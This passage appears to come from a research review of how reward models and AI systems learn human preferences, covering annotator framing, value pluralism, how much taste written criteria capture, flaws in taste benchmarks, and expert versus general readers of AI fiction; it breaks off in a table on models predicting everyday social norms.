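Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change people's verdicts. Participants watched a vehicle move around a grid. It lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared pairs of short routes, which can be judged by the points earned along the way or by how good the driver's decisions were. A route that picks up a coin but leads away from the destination may earn more points so far than one that heads straight there, even though the second shows better driving.

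In one experiment, the researchers taught people to use one of these two standards. Both trained groups followed their standard significantly more closely than an untrained group did, though each group had only ten people. The researchers also trained other participants on this game and tested them on a different one. Only those who had learned to count points showed the effect. The researchers suspect that the others were tired from judging decisions by explicit calculation.

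Another experiment changed only the question. Some people saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved verdicts towards counting points, by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decisions had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge the paths by the quality of the decision-making.

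The researchers had told everyone what earned points and did not try to change what people valued. They describe the result as a change in how people express their values, so it is not evidence that training alters taste. It does show, though, that the question "Which do you prefer?" can leave the standard open. A person comparing two posters might ask herself which one catches the eye or which one she would want to live with, and her answers could differ without her changing her mind about either poster.

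The experiment also suggests that teaching annotators a standard can make their verdicts more uniform without necessarily making them more useful. People trained to count points gave verdicts that fitted that standard better, but a reward model that learned from those verdicts led to worse driving than one that learned from the untrained group's.

### Disagreement that the options hide

Annotators can only disagree about the answers they see. If someone tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss, some people would want the reply to address her faith and others would prefer a secular reply. If annotators see only secular answers, their judgements cannot reveal this difference, and a single score may appear to work well.

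*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the variation among people with the variation among models. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the four to differ in values, for example one traditional, one secular and one balanced. They then had 21 language models answer the same requests freely, and used another model, GPT-4o, to judge which values those answers expressed.

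People's choices varied widely in every country, with most near the middle. Nearly all the models' answers in English leaned towards secular values and self-expression rather than tradition and security. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in variation. People chose from options that the researchers had designed to divide them, while the models wrote their own answers. The main analysis also covered only the roughly 70% of requests that concerned two kinds of values, so each person's scores rested on about 14 choices at most, and someone who picked at random could easily have ended up far from the middle. The models' scores were averages over all the relevant requests, which would reduce the effect of chance. But chance doesn't explain why 21 models leaned the same way.

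Zhang and colleagues found that a simple instruction makes models' answers more varied. When models wrote four answers separately, only 15% of the sets on average included one that expressed traditional values. When a model wrote all four together and was told to represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. The researchers then tried to train models towards particular values, using GPT-4o to choose the preferred answers. This usually worked with the more varied answers but made little difference with the separately written ones.

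Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so developers can see how opinions divide on a single request. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, which gives developers some data for learning individual tastes. Zhang and colleagues designed the dataset to support the personal scores and predicted spreads that a single reward model leaves out.

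### How far agreement goes

Defenders of the single score can reply that people agree about many cases, such as the least disputed behaviours in the survey by Strimling and colleagues. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. Whether relativists or realists are right makes little practical difference in these cases, because a machine can learn a verdict that everyone shares, whatever their reasons for sharing it.

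The study by Zhu and colleagues shows how far this reply holds for taste. All five designers agreed on 17% of pairs, four out of five agreed on 36%, and the remaining 47% split 3 to 2. If they had tossed coins, the figures would have been about 6%, 31% and 63%. The designers agreed more often than chance would predict, but on nearly half of the pairs a single designer could have reversed the result by changing her mind. The images came from four capable generators, and the designers would surely have agreed more often if some of the images had been clumsy. As generators improve, though, more of the choices will be close.

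This problem may affect acceptability less, because several answers can be acceptable at once. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 requests to chatbots, each with three annotators. For 79% of the requests, more than one answer was accepted by at least two annotators. This is a weak test, since an answer would pass half the time if each annotator tossed a coin. Even so, people who disagree about which condolence message is best may all agree that several would do and that a joke would not. A chatbot can rely on that agreement to avoid giving offence, but not to choose the best message.

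## How much of people's preference can be put into words or code

Most readers may agree that one story is better than another without being able to say why. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of this shared preference written criteria can capture. They gathered 2.8 million texts from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They inferred preferences from what had already happened to each text rather than asking people for ratings. For example, readers had voted for a story, a conference had accepted a paper, or an editor had put an article on a homepage.

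The records hold 317 million judgements, which the researchers turned into 42 prediction tasks. About 295 million of the judgements are reactions to news outlets' tweets or votes on jokes, so the data are less varied than the total suggests. Most of the judgements are recorded only as totals, such as a joke's final score. The main results come from 28 of the tasks.

### Programs, criteria and examples

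For each task, the researchers compared three predictors. The first uses only programs that run on the text. For code, a program can check whether a change makes a failing test pass. For stories, one program checks paragraph structure and whether verbs become more frequent, as a rough stand-in for rising action.

The second predictor adds criteria written in ordinary language, which a language model applies to each text. For stories, the criteria include reading aloud without stumbles and using small tensions to keep the reader turning pages. Most of the criteria came from search methods in which a language model looks at texts with their outcomes and proposes what separates the winners from the rest. Others came from a pool of 53,413 criteria in existing rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. The predictor still learns from examples how much weight to give each criterion, so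 it has an advantage over a person who has only the list.

The third predictor, the full model, is a language model trained on the texts and their outcomes, much like a reward model. The researchers trained one version on the text alone and another on the text plus criteria scores, then reported the better result, which slightly overstates the model's performance.

The articulability gap is the share of predictable preference that the full model learns but the programs and written criteria miss. The verifiability gap is the share that the written criteria capture beyond what the programs can.

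### Upvotes for short stories

The researchers score each predictor by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen text that people preferred above a randomly chosen one that they did not. If two popular stories score 9 and 4, and two unpopular ones score 6 and 2, the popular story scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gets 1.

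One task uses a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt and readers vote on them. On 7,008 stories, programs alone reached 0.609, programs and criteria together reached 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. Since guessing already earns 0.5, the articulability gap is:

(0.792 − 0.665) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.127 / 0.292 ≈ 43%

The criteria therefore captured about 57% of what the full model could predict. The full model still ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order, so the 57% does not measure how fully the criteria explain why people like stories.

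Some of the full model's lead may come from spurious cues, which predict votes without making a story better. The researchers listed 70 for this task, including the density of blank lines and the number of quotation marks. When they subtracted everything these cues could predict, the full model's score fell to 0.737. This correction can remove too much, because a cue such as length can go along with real quality. A less strict test adds the cues to the criteria predictor. The full model still adds 0.099, or 34% of the predictable signal, which matches the bottom of the paper's range of 34% to 43%.

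The criteria could also have been better. When the researchers pooled their criteria with those from other published search methods and added an allowance for criteria still unfound, the total came to 0.712. The gap depends heavily on which figures we compare:

| Full model | Criteria | Share the criteria miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.792, as trained | 0.665, the researchers' own | 43% |
| 0.737, without spurious cues | 0.665, the researchers' own | 30% |
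| 0.792, as trained | 0.712, pooled with an allowance | 27% |
| 0.737, without spurious cues | 0.712, pooled with an allowance | 11% |

The last figure is probably too low, since the correction took signal away from the full model but not from the criteria.

Timing is another problem. A predictor given only a story's posting time and place in the thread scored 0.829, better than any predictor that used the stories' text, presumably because early stories get more readers. Among stories from similar places in the thread, the full model's lead was about 30% smaller. The full model still seems to have learned something about stories that the criteria missed, but 43% probably overstates how much.

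### Estimating the criteria nobody found

A critic can always say that the right criterion exists and the researchers failed to think of it. They answered with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If nearly every animal in the latest catch belongs to a known species, few species probably remain. If many are new, the search has further to go. Here the species are criteria, and the researchers also needed to estimate how much the missing ones would be worth:

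value still unfound ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is how much the search has improved the AUC so far, and μ is the share of proposals in the latest round that were new. For stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the limit is 0.015 × 0.367 / (1 − 0.367), or about 0.009. The formula assumes that a search tends to find the most valuable criteria first.

To test the formula, the researchers stopped their searches at 30 different points and checked whether later gains stayed within the limit. A footnote reports that they did at all 30 points, but the detailed results show that they did at 18, with most of the failures early in a search.

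The pooled criteria are a tougher test. For stories, adding the criteria from other methods raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.703, a gain about four times the limit of 0.009. Pooling beat the limit on ten of the thirteen tasks where the researchers could compare them. The formula may describe what the same search would find if it continued, but other searches can find more. With the best pooled criteria and allowance, the average gap across the thirteen tasks fell from 38% to 21%. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and a good editor might reduce the gap further.

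### Results by field

The table gives one task from each field, with the gap before any correction for spurious cues.

| Field | What the predictors had to predict | Programs | With criteria | Full model | Articulability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Readers' votes for stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |
| Academia | Citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
| Mathematics | Votes for forum answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
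| Humour | Votes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |
| Journalism | The BBC's most-read list | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 14% |
| Law | Agency replies to public comments | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 12% |
| Coding | Accepted forum answers | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 12% |

There are gaps even in mathematics and coding, which developers usually treat as fields where software can check the answer. On the mathematics forum, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept. A correct answer can still be long-winded or pitched at the wrong level. The largest gap in coding, 28%, concerns which proposed changes a project's maintainers accept, but the researchers call the full model used there provisional because they did not train it in the standard way.

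The gaps are less certain outside fiction and academia. After the harsh correction for spurious cues, the full model stayed ahead of the criteria on only three of thirteen tasks: votes for stories, citations, and one task about public comments. Spangher and colleagues reasonably argue that the correction removes so much real quality that the other ten results are uninformative, but those ten gaps remain unconfirmed.

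Written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable signal in votes for jokes, although the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. One of the best criteria was whether the joke misdirects the reader and then reveals something. Programs typically captured only about 30% across the field. It is hard to write code that finds a good twist, even though a criterion can describe one in a sentence.

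Another of the strongest criteria for jokes was "virality/shareability". Someone with no sense of humour could not apply it, nor could they apply the museum rubric's requirement for intrigue. The language model can, presumably because it was trained on many jokes and people's reactions to them. The study therefore counts a preference as articulable if a language model can apply the words used to describe it, which is a looser standard than codifiability. By the stricter standard, the gap in humour would be larger than 15%.

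The tasks closest to social acceptability concern posts that Reddit moderators removed. In four communities for longer writing, a single predictor that used the criteria for all four scored only 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. When the researchers fitted the same criteria to each community separately, the scores ranged from 0.696 to 0.837. Much of what had seemed impossible to put into words was disagreement between communities about which criteria matter.

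Written rules do not guarantee agreement even within one profession. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applying the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules did not.

### Crowds and experts

The researchers grouped the tasks by who decided the outcome: crowds who vote, gatekeepers such as editors who accept or reject each submission, and expert selectors who choose a few winners from a large pool. The full model's typical lead over the criteria was 0.047 for crowd votes, 0.044 for gatekeepers and 0.022 for expert selection. The lead also tended to be larger on tasks where more people decided each outcome.

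Spangher and colleagues connect this to Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. They also suggest that prize juries favour reasons they can state because they have to defend their choices. But their own measure of accountability did not clearly predict the gap.

The contrast may also arise because expert selections were the hardest outcomes to predict. When nothing predicts an outcome well, one predictor cannot lead another by much. For instance, the paper reports no gap for a yearly list of the fifty best very short stories. The criteria scored 0.605 and the full model 0.593, so neither had learned much about the selectors' taste. Within academia, the criteria captured similar shares of the predictable signal: 58% for citations, which measure attention as well as merit, 61% for acceptance at a conference and 64% for selection as one of its highlights.

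Votes also depend on more than the text. A story posted early gets more votes partly because more people see it, whereas a jury reads every finalist. The number of judges and similar properties explain only about 15% of the variation in gaps between tasks, so we mostly don't know why preferences in some fields are harder to put into words.

### What the criteria missed

Two annotators read texts that the full model had scored much higher than the criteria had. They most often noticed clear writing, a twist or surprise, and novelty. For example, the full model gave the BBC headline "Aphantasia: A life without mental images" a 62% chance of being among the most-read articles, while the criteria gave it 10%.

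Turning such observations into new criteria closed little of the gap, and on most tasks widened it by adding noise. The same property can accompany both errors and correct judgements. For example, curious or explanatory headlines were common both among successful articles that the criteria had underrated and among unsuccessful articles that they had judged correctly. A rule that favours curiosity would therefore correct some errors and create others.

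Some criteria also need knowledge of other texts. When the researchers asked the language model whether regular readers would find a joke cheap or overused, it said yes for 99% of jokes. It saw one joke at a time and had nothing to compare it with. For citations, giving the criteria predictor a crude memory of how similar papers had fared closed 46% of the gap without adding any criteria. The same memory did not help with jokes.

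To test how much of people's preference can be put into words, researchers had a language model write a 60-word description of each story without access to its vote count. A predictor trained on the descriptions of all 76,867 training stories scored 0.771, while a model trained on the full stories scored 0.802. The descriptions therefore kept about 77% of the full model's lead over the criteria. In a smaller test, plot summaries with no praise or blame worked almost as well as the original descriptions.

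Most of what the full model used could thus be put into words about each story, but nobody managed to write a general rule for getting from those words to a verdict. Sibley would have expected no such rule for his vases either, but a system that has seen thousands of described vases with verdicts could still guess well. The language model that wrote the descriptions may have used some taste in choosing what to mention, though, so they may not be completely neutral.

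Part of what the full model learned also went out of date. The researchers trained a version on jokes from 2018 and earlier, then tested it on jokes from 2019 and 2020. It beat the criteria by 0.007, compared with 0.060 for the version trained on all years. On press releases, a model trained on older examples did worse than the criteria. The criteria held up much better, although the comparison favours them because the researchers had used examples from all years to find them. The full model lost little on news articles and conference papers. A model's learned taste in jokes may therefore need regular updating, which fits Alexander's comparison of taste with fashion.

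### Choosing a winner

AUC compares texts from anywhere in the collection, but a developer often wants the best of a few candidates. Selection regret therefore compares predictors within groups where people had preferred some texts to others, such as all the answers to one question. Each predictor picks one text from each group. Selection regret is how much more often the full model's pick was a text people had preferred than the other predictor's pick was.

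| What people preferred | Groups | Random choice | Criteria | Full model | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted mathematics answers | 992 | 42.4% | 50.1% | 56.8% | 6.7 points |
| Upvoted stories | 523 | 54.2% | 66.7% | 72.8% | 6.1 points |
| Upvoted mathematics answers | 1,140 | 50.0% | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 points |
| Public comments that changed a rule | 69 | 45.3% | 42.0% | 52.2% | 10.1 points |
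| Code changes that maintainers accepted | 202 | 80.9% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 0 points |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the fourth is not, because there were so few groups. For stories, the full model picked a winner for 32 more of the 523 prompts than the criteria did. That is a modest improvement for one choice, but it could add up in training, where a reward model makes many such comparisons.

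The paper reports that when the two predictors disagreed about citations, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other. The papers in that task did not fall into natural groups for comparison, so the researchers compared every possible pair. The ratio is therefore another way of expressing the difference in AUC, not separate evidence that the full model chooses better.

The researchers then tested what happens when a developer selects texts by written criteria alone. For each prompt, they had three fairly small language models write 18 candidates under varied instructions, and added the human texts to the pool. On average, the text that the full model scored highest ranked at about the 70th percentile by the criteria, while the text that scored highest on the criteria ranked at only about the 60th percentile by the full model. For one prompt about a necromancer, the top text by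 the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and scored highly for escalation and payoff. The full model's top text was a first-person account with no dialogue and a stronger voice.

Spangher and colleagues conclude that emphasising written criteria loses unwritten preference, while emphasising unwritten preference loses much less of what the written criteria measure. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The difference is plausible because the full model can learn whatever the criteria detect, but the criteria cannot reward qualities they leave out. The evidence is thin, however, because the researchers did not ask readers which of the generated texts they preferred, or train a writing model on either score.

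### Rubrics and examples in reward models

Other researchers who build reward models describe a similar trade-off. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that reward models trained on examples lead on two standard tests, RewardBench and RM-Bench, but that their scores are opaque and can depend on superficial features. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces such errors to the training data. A recorded choice between two answers does not show which qualities decided it, so the model has to infer them from patterns across many similar pairs.

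According to *CDRRM* (2026), earlier methods for generating rubrics often produced coarse, overlapping criteria. *Support Vector Rubrics* tries to combine the two approaches by learning from pairs of answers how much weight to give each written criterion. Developers can then see which criteria produced a score. This method is similar to the criteria predictor in the study by Spangher and colleagues, and it would probably have the same weakness on stories, because changing the weights can't account for a quality that none of the criteria measures.

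Models trained on examples lead on standard tests, but this only weakly supports the articulability gap. Spangher and colleagues point out that existing tests of this kind mostly concern correctness, ordinary chat or safety. An independent study comparing rubrics with examples on stories or posters, using new human judgments, would be more useful.

### Learned but not stated

The full model is a program, a version of Llama-3.1 with eight billion parameters. The articulability gap is therefore the difference between what people and language models have managed to state and what a system can learn. It does not show that any part of taste is uncomputable. If anything, it shows that the part it measures can be computed, since the model correctly predicted verdicts that the written criteria got wrong.

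The size of the gap also depends on the technology. Better criteria shrink it, as the pooled criteria did, and a better full model widens it. On one mathematics task, each doubling of the training data raised the full model's AUC by about 0.03, with no sign of levelling off. A figure such as 43% applies to one set of criteria and one model, and is weak evidence of how much of the appeal of stories is beyond words. Spangher and colleagues tested and rejected many other explanations for the gap, but they say they have not shown that it is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, as held by a person.

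The gap also leaves out what the full model failed to predict. Some of this is chance, such as who opened the forum that evening, and some is personal taste that other readers do not share. Some depends on things outside the text. None of the predictors distinguished the *Saturday Night Live* sketches that the producers aired from those they cut after rehearsal, perhaps because a script does not show how the performance went. With only 72 sketches, though, the study could have missed a weak signal.

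The remainder may also include shared judgement that a better model could learn. For conference papers, the researchers split each paper's reviewers into two random halves. The average score from one half predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model. This gap overstates what the model missed, because the reviews helped to determine the decision. But the two halves agreed moderately well with each other, so the reviewers shared some view of the papers beyond chance and personal taste. For most other tasks, the researchers had only one outcome per text, so they could not measure how much people agreed.

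Spangher and colleagues suggest that AI may never surpass people in fields such as creative writing, where preferences are especially hard to state. They call some of their advice on this speculative, and the suggestion does not follow from the gap between a rubric and a model trained on examples. A large gap is a good reason not to train a writing model on a rubric alone, but it also means that a model learned from examples what the rubric missed, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach a machine taste. Predicting votes for stories is also a different task from writing them, and the study did not ask readers to compare human and machine stories.

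Their better argument, which doesn't depend on the gap, concerns who is speaking. They suggest that part of the point of fiction, humour and music is to show that the speaker and the listener share an understanding, so the speaker's identity can matter more than the words. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch gave the example of a genuine love letter. If readers want this shared understanding from a story, a machine could match every quality on the page and still disappoint them. To find out how many readers want it, researchers would have to show people the same story and vary who they believe wrote it.

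## How well models predict what people find good

Qwen3-VL-8B is a small open model that can compare images. On TasteBench, the test of taste in Wu, Zeng and colleagues' *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026), it chose the item that experts preferred in 95% of pairs. On Zhu and colleagues' test with the ten graphic designers whose majority choices sometimes formed cycles, it scored 54%, barely better than chance. A third study from the same year found that an AI system predicted people's ratings of photographs better than other people did. The three tests measured different things, which is why their results seem to conflict.

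### Predicting one person's ratings

In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) built a system that interviews a person before predicting their taste in images. They recruited 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men. Each person rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, then typed answers to 35 questions from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions covered subjects they liked, images that had given them goosebumps and things they avoided in daily life, and the model chose each question based on earlier answers.

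To predict one woman's ratings of photographs, the researchers first trained a neural network on many people's average ratings, then adjusted it to hers. Claude then looked at photographs whose ratings a simple trial model had predicted badly, reread the interview notes, and described features that might matter to her. A second language model scored how well each description fitted each photograph, and a final program combined those scores with the network's prediction.

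On 45 photographs held back from training, the full system was wrong by 0.549 points on average, compared with 0.561 for the network alone. The improvement was only 2.3%, though it was larger for the 59 cases in which someone had given a photograph a 5. Without the interview, the system's error was 0.552, so the interview made very little difference. The researchers say it played a crucial role, though, because without it the system did not significantly beat the network.

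Five other participants also predicted each person's ratings of the 45 photographs, after studying her other 255 ratings and a summary of her interview. The system had a smaller error than the best of the five for 22 of the 30 people, and the network alone also did so for 22. A close friend might have done better, since the human predictors were strangers who each had to learn five people's tastes and make 225 predictions. The whole experiment took them about three hours, including their own ratings and interview.

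Abe and colleagues suggest that people predict others' ratings badly because their own taste gets in the way. They found that a predictor who liked a photograph more than the other person did also tended to guess too high. This is weak evidence of bias, because both differences are measured from the other person's rating. If she gives a photograph an unusually low score, the predictor's guess and his own rating will probably both be higher than hers, even if he ignored his own taste entirely.

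When the participants rated the 45 photographs again more than two weeks later, their new ratings differed from their old ones by more than the system's average error. The researchers conclude that an AI system may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that same person can later.

A system can predict a person's rating more accurately than her own second rating does, just by learning what she usually thinks. Suppose a woman is equally likely to give a certain photograph 3, 3.5 or 4, depending on her mood. A system that always predicts 3.5 will be wrong by 0.33 points on average, while her own second rating will differ from her first by an average of 0.44, because her mood affects both ratings. Her changing mood also means that no system could predict her ratings perfectly, and that some of the remaining error doesn't measure how well the system has learned her taste.

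### Choosing between competent designs

Zhu and colleagues tested whether existing models could predict which of two AI-made designs a majority of five designers would prefer. The best of three specialised scoring models, HPSv2.1, matched the majority's choice on 54.3% of pairs. It was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, but most of those images were in a photographic style. Another scorer, which is given only the image, not the request, matched the majority on 49.9% of pairs.

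Six general models that can read both images and text scored between 50.9% and 53.9%. The researchers showed them each pair in both orders, and many models kept choosing the same position, the worst on 87% of pairs. The researchers counted these contradictory answers as half right. On pairs where a model chose the same image both times, it agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time, so the models had learned something about design, but their preference for a position largely hid it. All six were open models of modest size, and the researchers did not test the leading commercial ones.

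The designers often disagreed too. Two designers from the same group chose the same image in about 58% of pairs. They agreed most on whether the requested text appeared correctly (61%) and least on colour harmony (55%). On the same measure, two people comparing photograph-style images agree about 65% of the time.

The 74.1% accuracy reported for a single designer is inflated, which makes all the models look poor by comparison. It counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority she is supposed to predict, so five people tossing coins would score almost 69%. A fairer measure is how often a designer agrees with the majority of the other four. With ties counted as half, the reported splits imply about 60%.

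The researchers also trained a small model on the designers' own choices, and it reached 61.1%. By the fairer measure, it predicted the panel about as well as a fellow designer would. However, its accuracy hardly depended on how much the designers agreed:

| How the five designers split | Share of pairs | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 36% | 60% |
| 3 to 2 | 47% | 60% |

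A model that shared the designers' taste should be right on about 80% of the pairs where all five agreed, even allowing for the 6% or so of all pairs on which five random choices would agree. The trained model was right on 61.1%, so it missed some of the taste that the designers shared. That score may also be slightly too high, because the researchers picked this version partly because it scored best on these pairs.

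### When a test of taste is too easy to pass

TasteBench consists of 250 pairs of posters and other images, brand designs, book covers or passages, and technical work such as diagrams. Three experts chose the better item in each pair based on craft, coherence and fit to the brief. Wu and colleagues then looked for ways to pass the test without taste and found two.

The first was to always choose the item listed first. This scored 95.6% because the people who made the pairs had usually put the better item first. Putting the items in random order fixes this, and the fix can be checked by confirming that always choosing the first item scores about 50%. When the researchers did this for 107 of the pairs, the share with the better item first fell from 91.6% to 49.5%.

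The second was to read the filenames. Some contained words such as "good", and a rule that looked for such clues scored 91.2%. A model that could see the filenames might score well without looking at the designs. To prevent this, researchers should remove revealing words, then check that a program given only the filenames does no better than chance.

The researchers shuffled the order of the items in each pair before testing five models, so a preference for the first item cannot explain the scores. All five models got all 170 book, brand and technology pairs right. On the 80 visual pairs, they scored between 84% and 91%. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 differed by one pair overall, so the test could not show which was better.

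A third flaw, evident from these perfect scores, is that most of the pairs were too easy. The experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250, and they chose the item that was meant to be better in all 225 pairs the researchers checked. Wu and colleagues recommend treating a category in which every model scores perfectly as unmeasured, and replacing its pairs with harder ones. They picked out 107 harder pairs from the existing set, but the models still got every book, brand and technology pair right. Scores on the visual pairs fell to between 68% and 83%, partly because the researchers had chosen pairs that these same models got wrong.

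Harder pairs also create a problem, because experts disagree about them more. TasteBench requires at least 60% of the experts to agree, but with three experts and two options, at least two always agree, so the rule excludes nothing. A stricter rule would remove the close calls that the test needs.

A better solution is to ask more people. Suppose 60% of all designers would prefer poster A to poster B. A panel of five would choose A only about 68% of the time, so a model that correctly predicted what most designers prefer would often be marked wrong. With 51 designers, the majority would choose A about 93% of the time. A panel that large would be expensive, since Zhu and colleagues paid their designers about $90 an hour.

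### Expert and ordinary readers

The choice of judges can matter a lot when evaluating creative writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024. For 30 of the authors, they also trained a separate version of ChatGPT on each author's complete works.

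The judges were 28 of these trained writers, who never judged their own passages, and 516 other readers with a college education. They compared one human and one AI passage at a time without knowing which was which. The paper mostly reports odds ratios, but the share of comparisons in which each group thought the AI passage was better written is easier to follow. The first row is calculated from those ratios:

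| How the AI passage was produced | Expert readers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | about 27% | about 57% |
| Training on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

General readers and experts had opposite preferences on the first kind of AI writing. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would learn to give higher scores to passages that the experts mostly rejected. Researchers would not see this problem in the model's accuracy, because they would be testing it against the same kind of reader, whose choices it could predict quite well.

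Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons readers gave. Ordinary readers tended to mention flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. The paper also reports a stronger expert preference, 82.7%, for human writing over the first kind of AI passage. That figure may be based on the majority verdict for each pair. If three experts each independently chose the human passage 73% of the time, a majority would choose it about 82% of the time.

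The experts also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement on writing quality was 0.41 and the general readers' was 0.08. General readers clearly preferred AI writing on average, but that average was a poor guide to what any one of them would choose. Hume would probably have trusted the experts, who had more practice and had compared more books. But the experts had similar training, so some of their agreement may reflect what creative writing programmes teach.

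Training models on an author's books changed how experts judged the AI passages. A program that detects AI writing identified 97% of these passages before the training and 3% after it. Before the training, experts liked passages less the more machine-like the program rated them, but general readers did not. Clichés and similar habits explained about 16% of the link between sounding machine-like and losing the experts' votes before the training, and almost none afterwards. The experts therefore seem to have disliked something that training on more suitable examples could largely remove.

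A newer model did well with general readers without such training. In 2026 the *New York Times* published a quiz with five pairs of short passages, each pair with one passage by a human and one by AI. According to SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine*, more than 86,000 people took it and 54% preferred the AI passages. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.5 and reports that it saw each human passage before writing its own version. The model could therefore borrow the author's scene and ideas. Readers split evenly over its version of a passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*. The quiz-takers also chose to take part, and FlowingData (2026) notes that such short extracts do not test whether a writer can stay coherent over a longer piece.

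These comparisons hid the author because readers care who wrote a story. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, participants read poems and stories by ChatGPT and gave them lower ratings if told that a machine had written them.

In another study, led by Deena Skolnick Weisberg at Villanova University, 1,682 people rated a short story after being told, truthfully or not, that a person or ChatGPT had written it. ChatGPT's stories scored higher on average than human ones, and stories labelled as human scored higher than those labelled as ChatGPT's, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026) reports that ChatGPT stories falsely labelled as human scored highest.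 The study used only three stories of each kind, so it is weak evidence on whether ChatGPT generally writes better stories than people do. But the effect of the labels shows that a model that sees only the text will miss part of what affects readers' ratings.

### Why the results differ

The same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 95% on one image test and 54% on the other, probably mainly because the choices in the second were closer in quality. Wu and colleagues paired good work with bad, which most people could tell apart, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared images from four capable generators, on which even professional designers often disagree. Subject matter explains only part of the gap, since the model still scored 84% on TasteBench's visual pairs.

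The trained model did poorly even when all five designers agreed, so close choices do not explain those errors. It probably had too few examples of expert taste. It had only the designers' choices on a limited set of requests, and the existing scorers had learned mainly from people comparing a different kind of picture. Training on the designers' choices raised accuracy from 54% to 61%, and a larger collection might raise it further.

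The photograph study avoided much of this difficulty. Abe and colleagues chose equal numbers of photographs with low, medium and high average ratings, so many of the differences in quality were probably obvious. They also gave the system 255 ratings from the person whose taste it had to predict. The general readers' low agreement about writing suggests that predicting an individual's taste is much harder without such examples.

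Even so, some of what the system learned may have been how each person uses the rating scale, rather than their taste. One person may rarely give more than a 3, while another gives most photographs a 4, even if both would put the photographs in the same order. The researchers measured errors in points partly because people use the scale differently, but a system that learns these habits will make smaller errors on this measure than one that predicts the group's average. Knowing the habits doesn't help predict which of two photographs someone would choose to hang on her wall, because that depends only on the order she puts them in.

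## How well models predict what people find socially acceptable

Social acceptability may be easier to predict than taste, because a model can often just predict the average opinion. A dinner guest who wants to avoid giving offence, for example, needs to know what people at the table generally find acceptable more than any one person's unusual opinion. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained an early system called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. It matched people's verdicts on 92.8% of new cases, compared with 60.2% for the general-purpose model GPT-3. By 2025, general-purpose models could estimate many everyday norms accurately.

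### Everyday norms in the United States

Strimling and colleagues paired each of 37 behaviours, such as flirting, belching and playing cards, with each of 15 situations, such as a lift, a job interview and one's own room. Each participant rated 50 of the 555 combinations. In May 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating for every combination, to two decimal places. They asked five times and averaged the answers.

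The estimates explained 89% of the variation in people's average ratings. They were wrong by 0.68 points on average on the scale from 0 to 9, and every one of the 555 participants was further from the averages than that. In August the researchers repeated the test with three newer models:

| Model | Average error | Participants it beat | Participants it beat using whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
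| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
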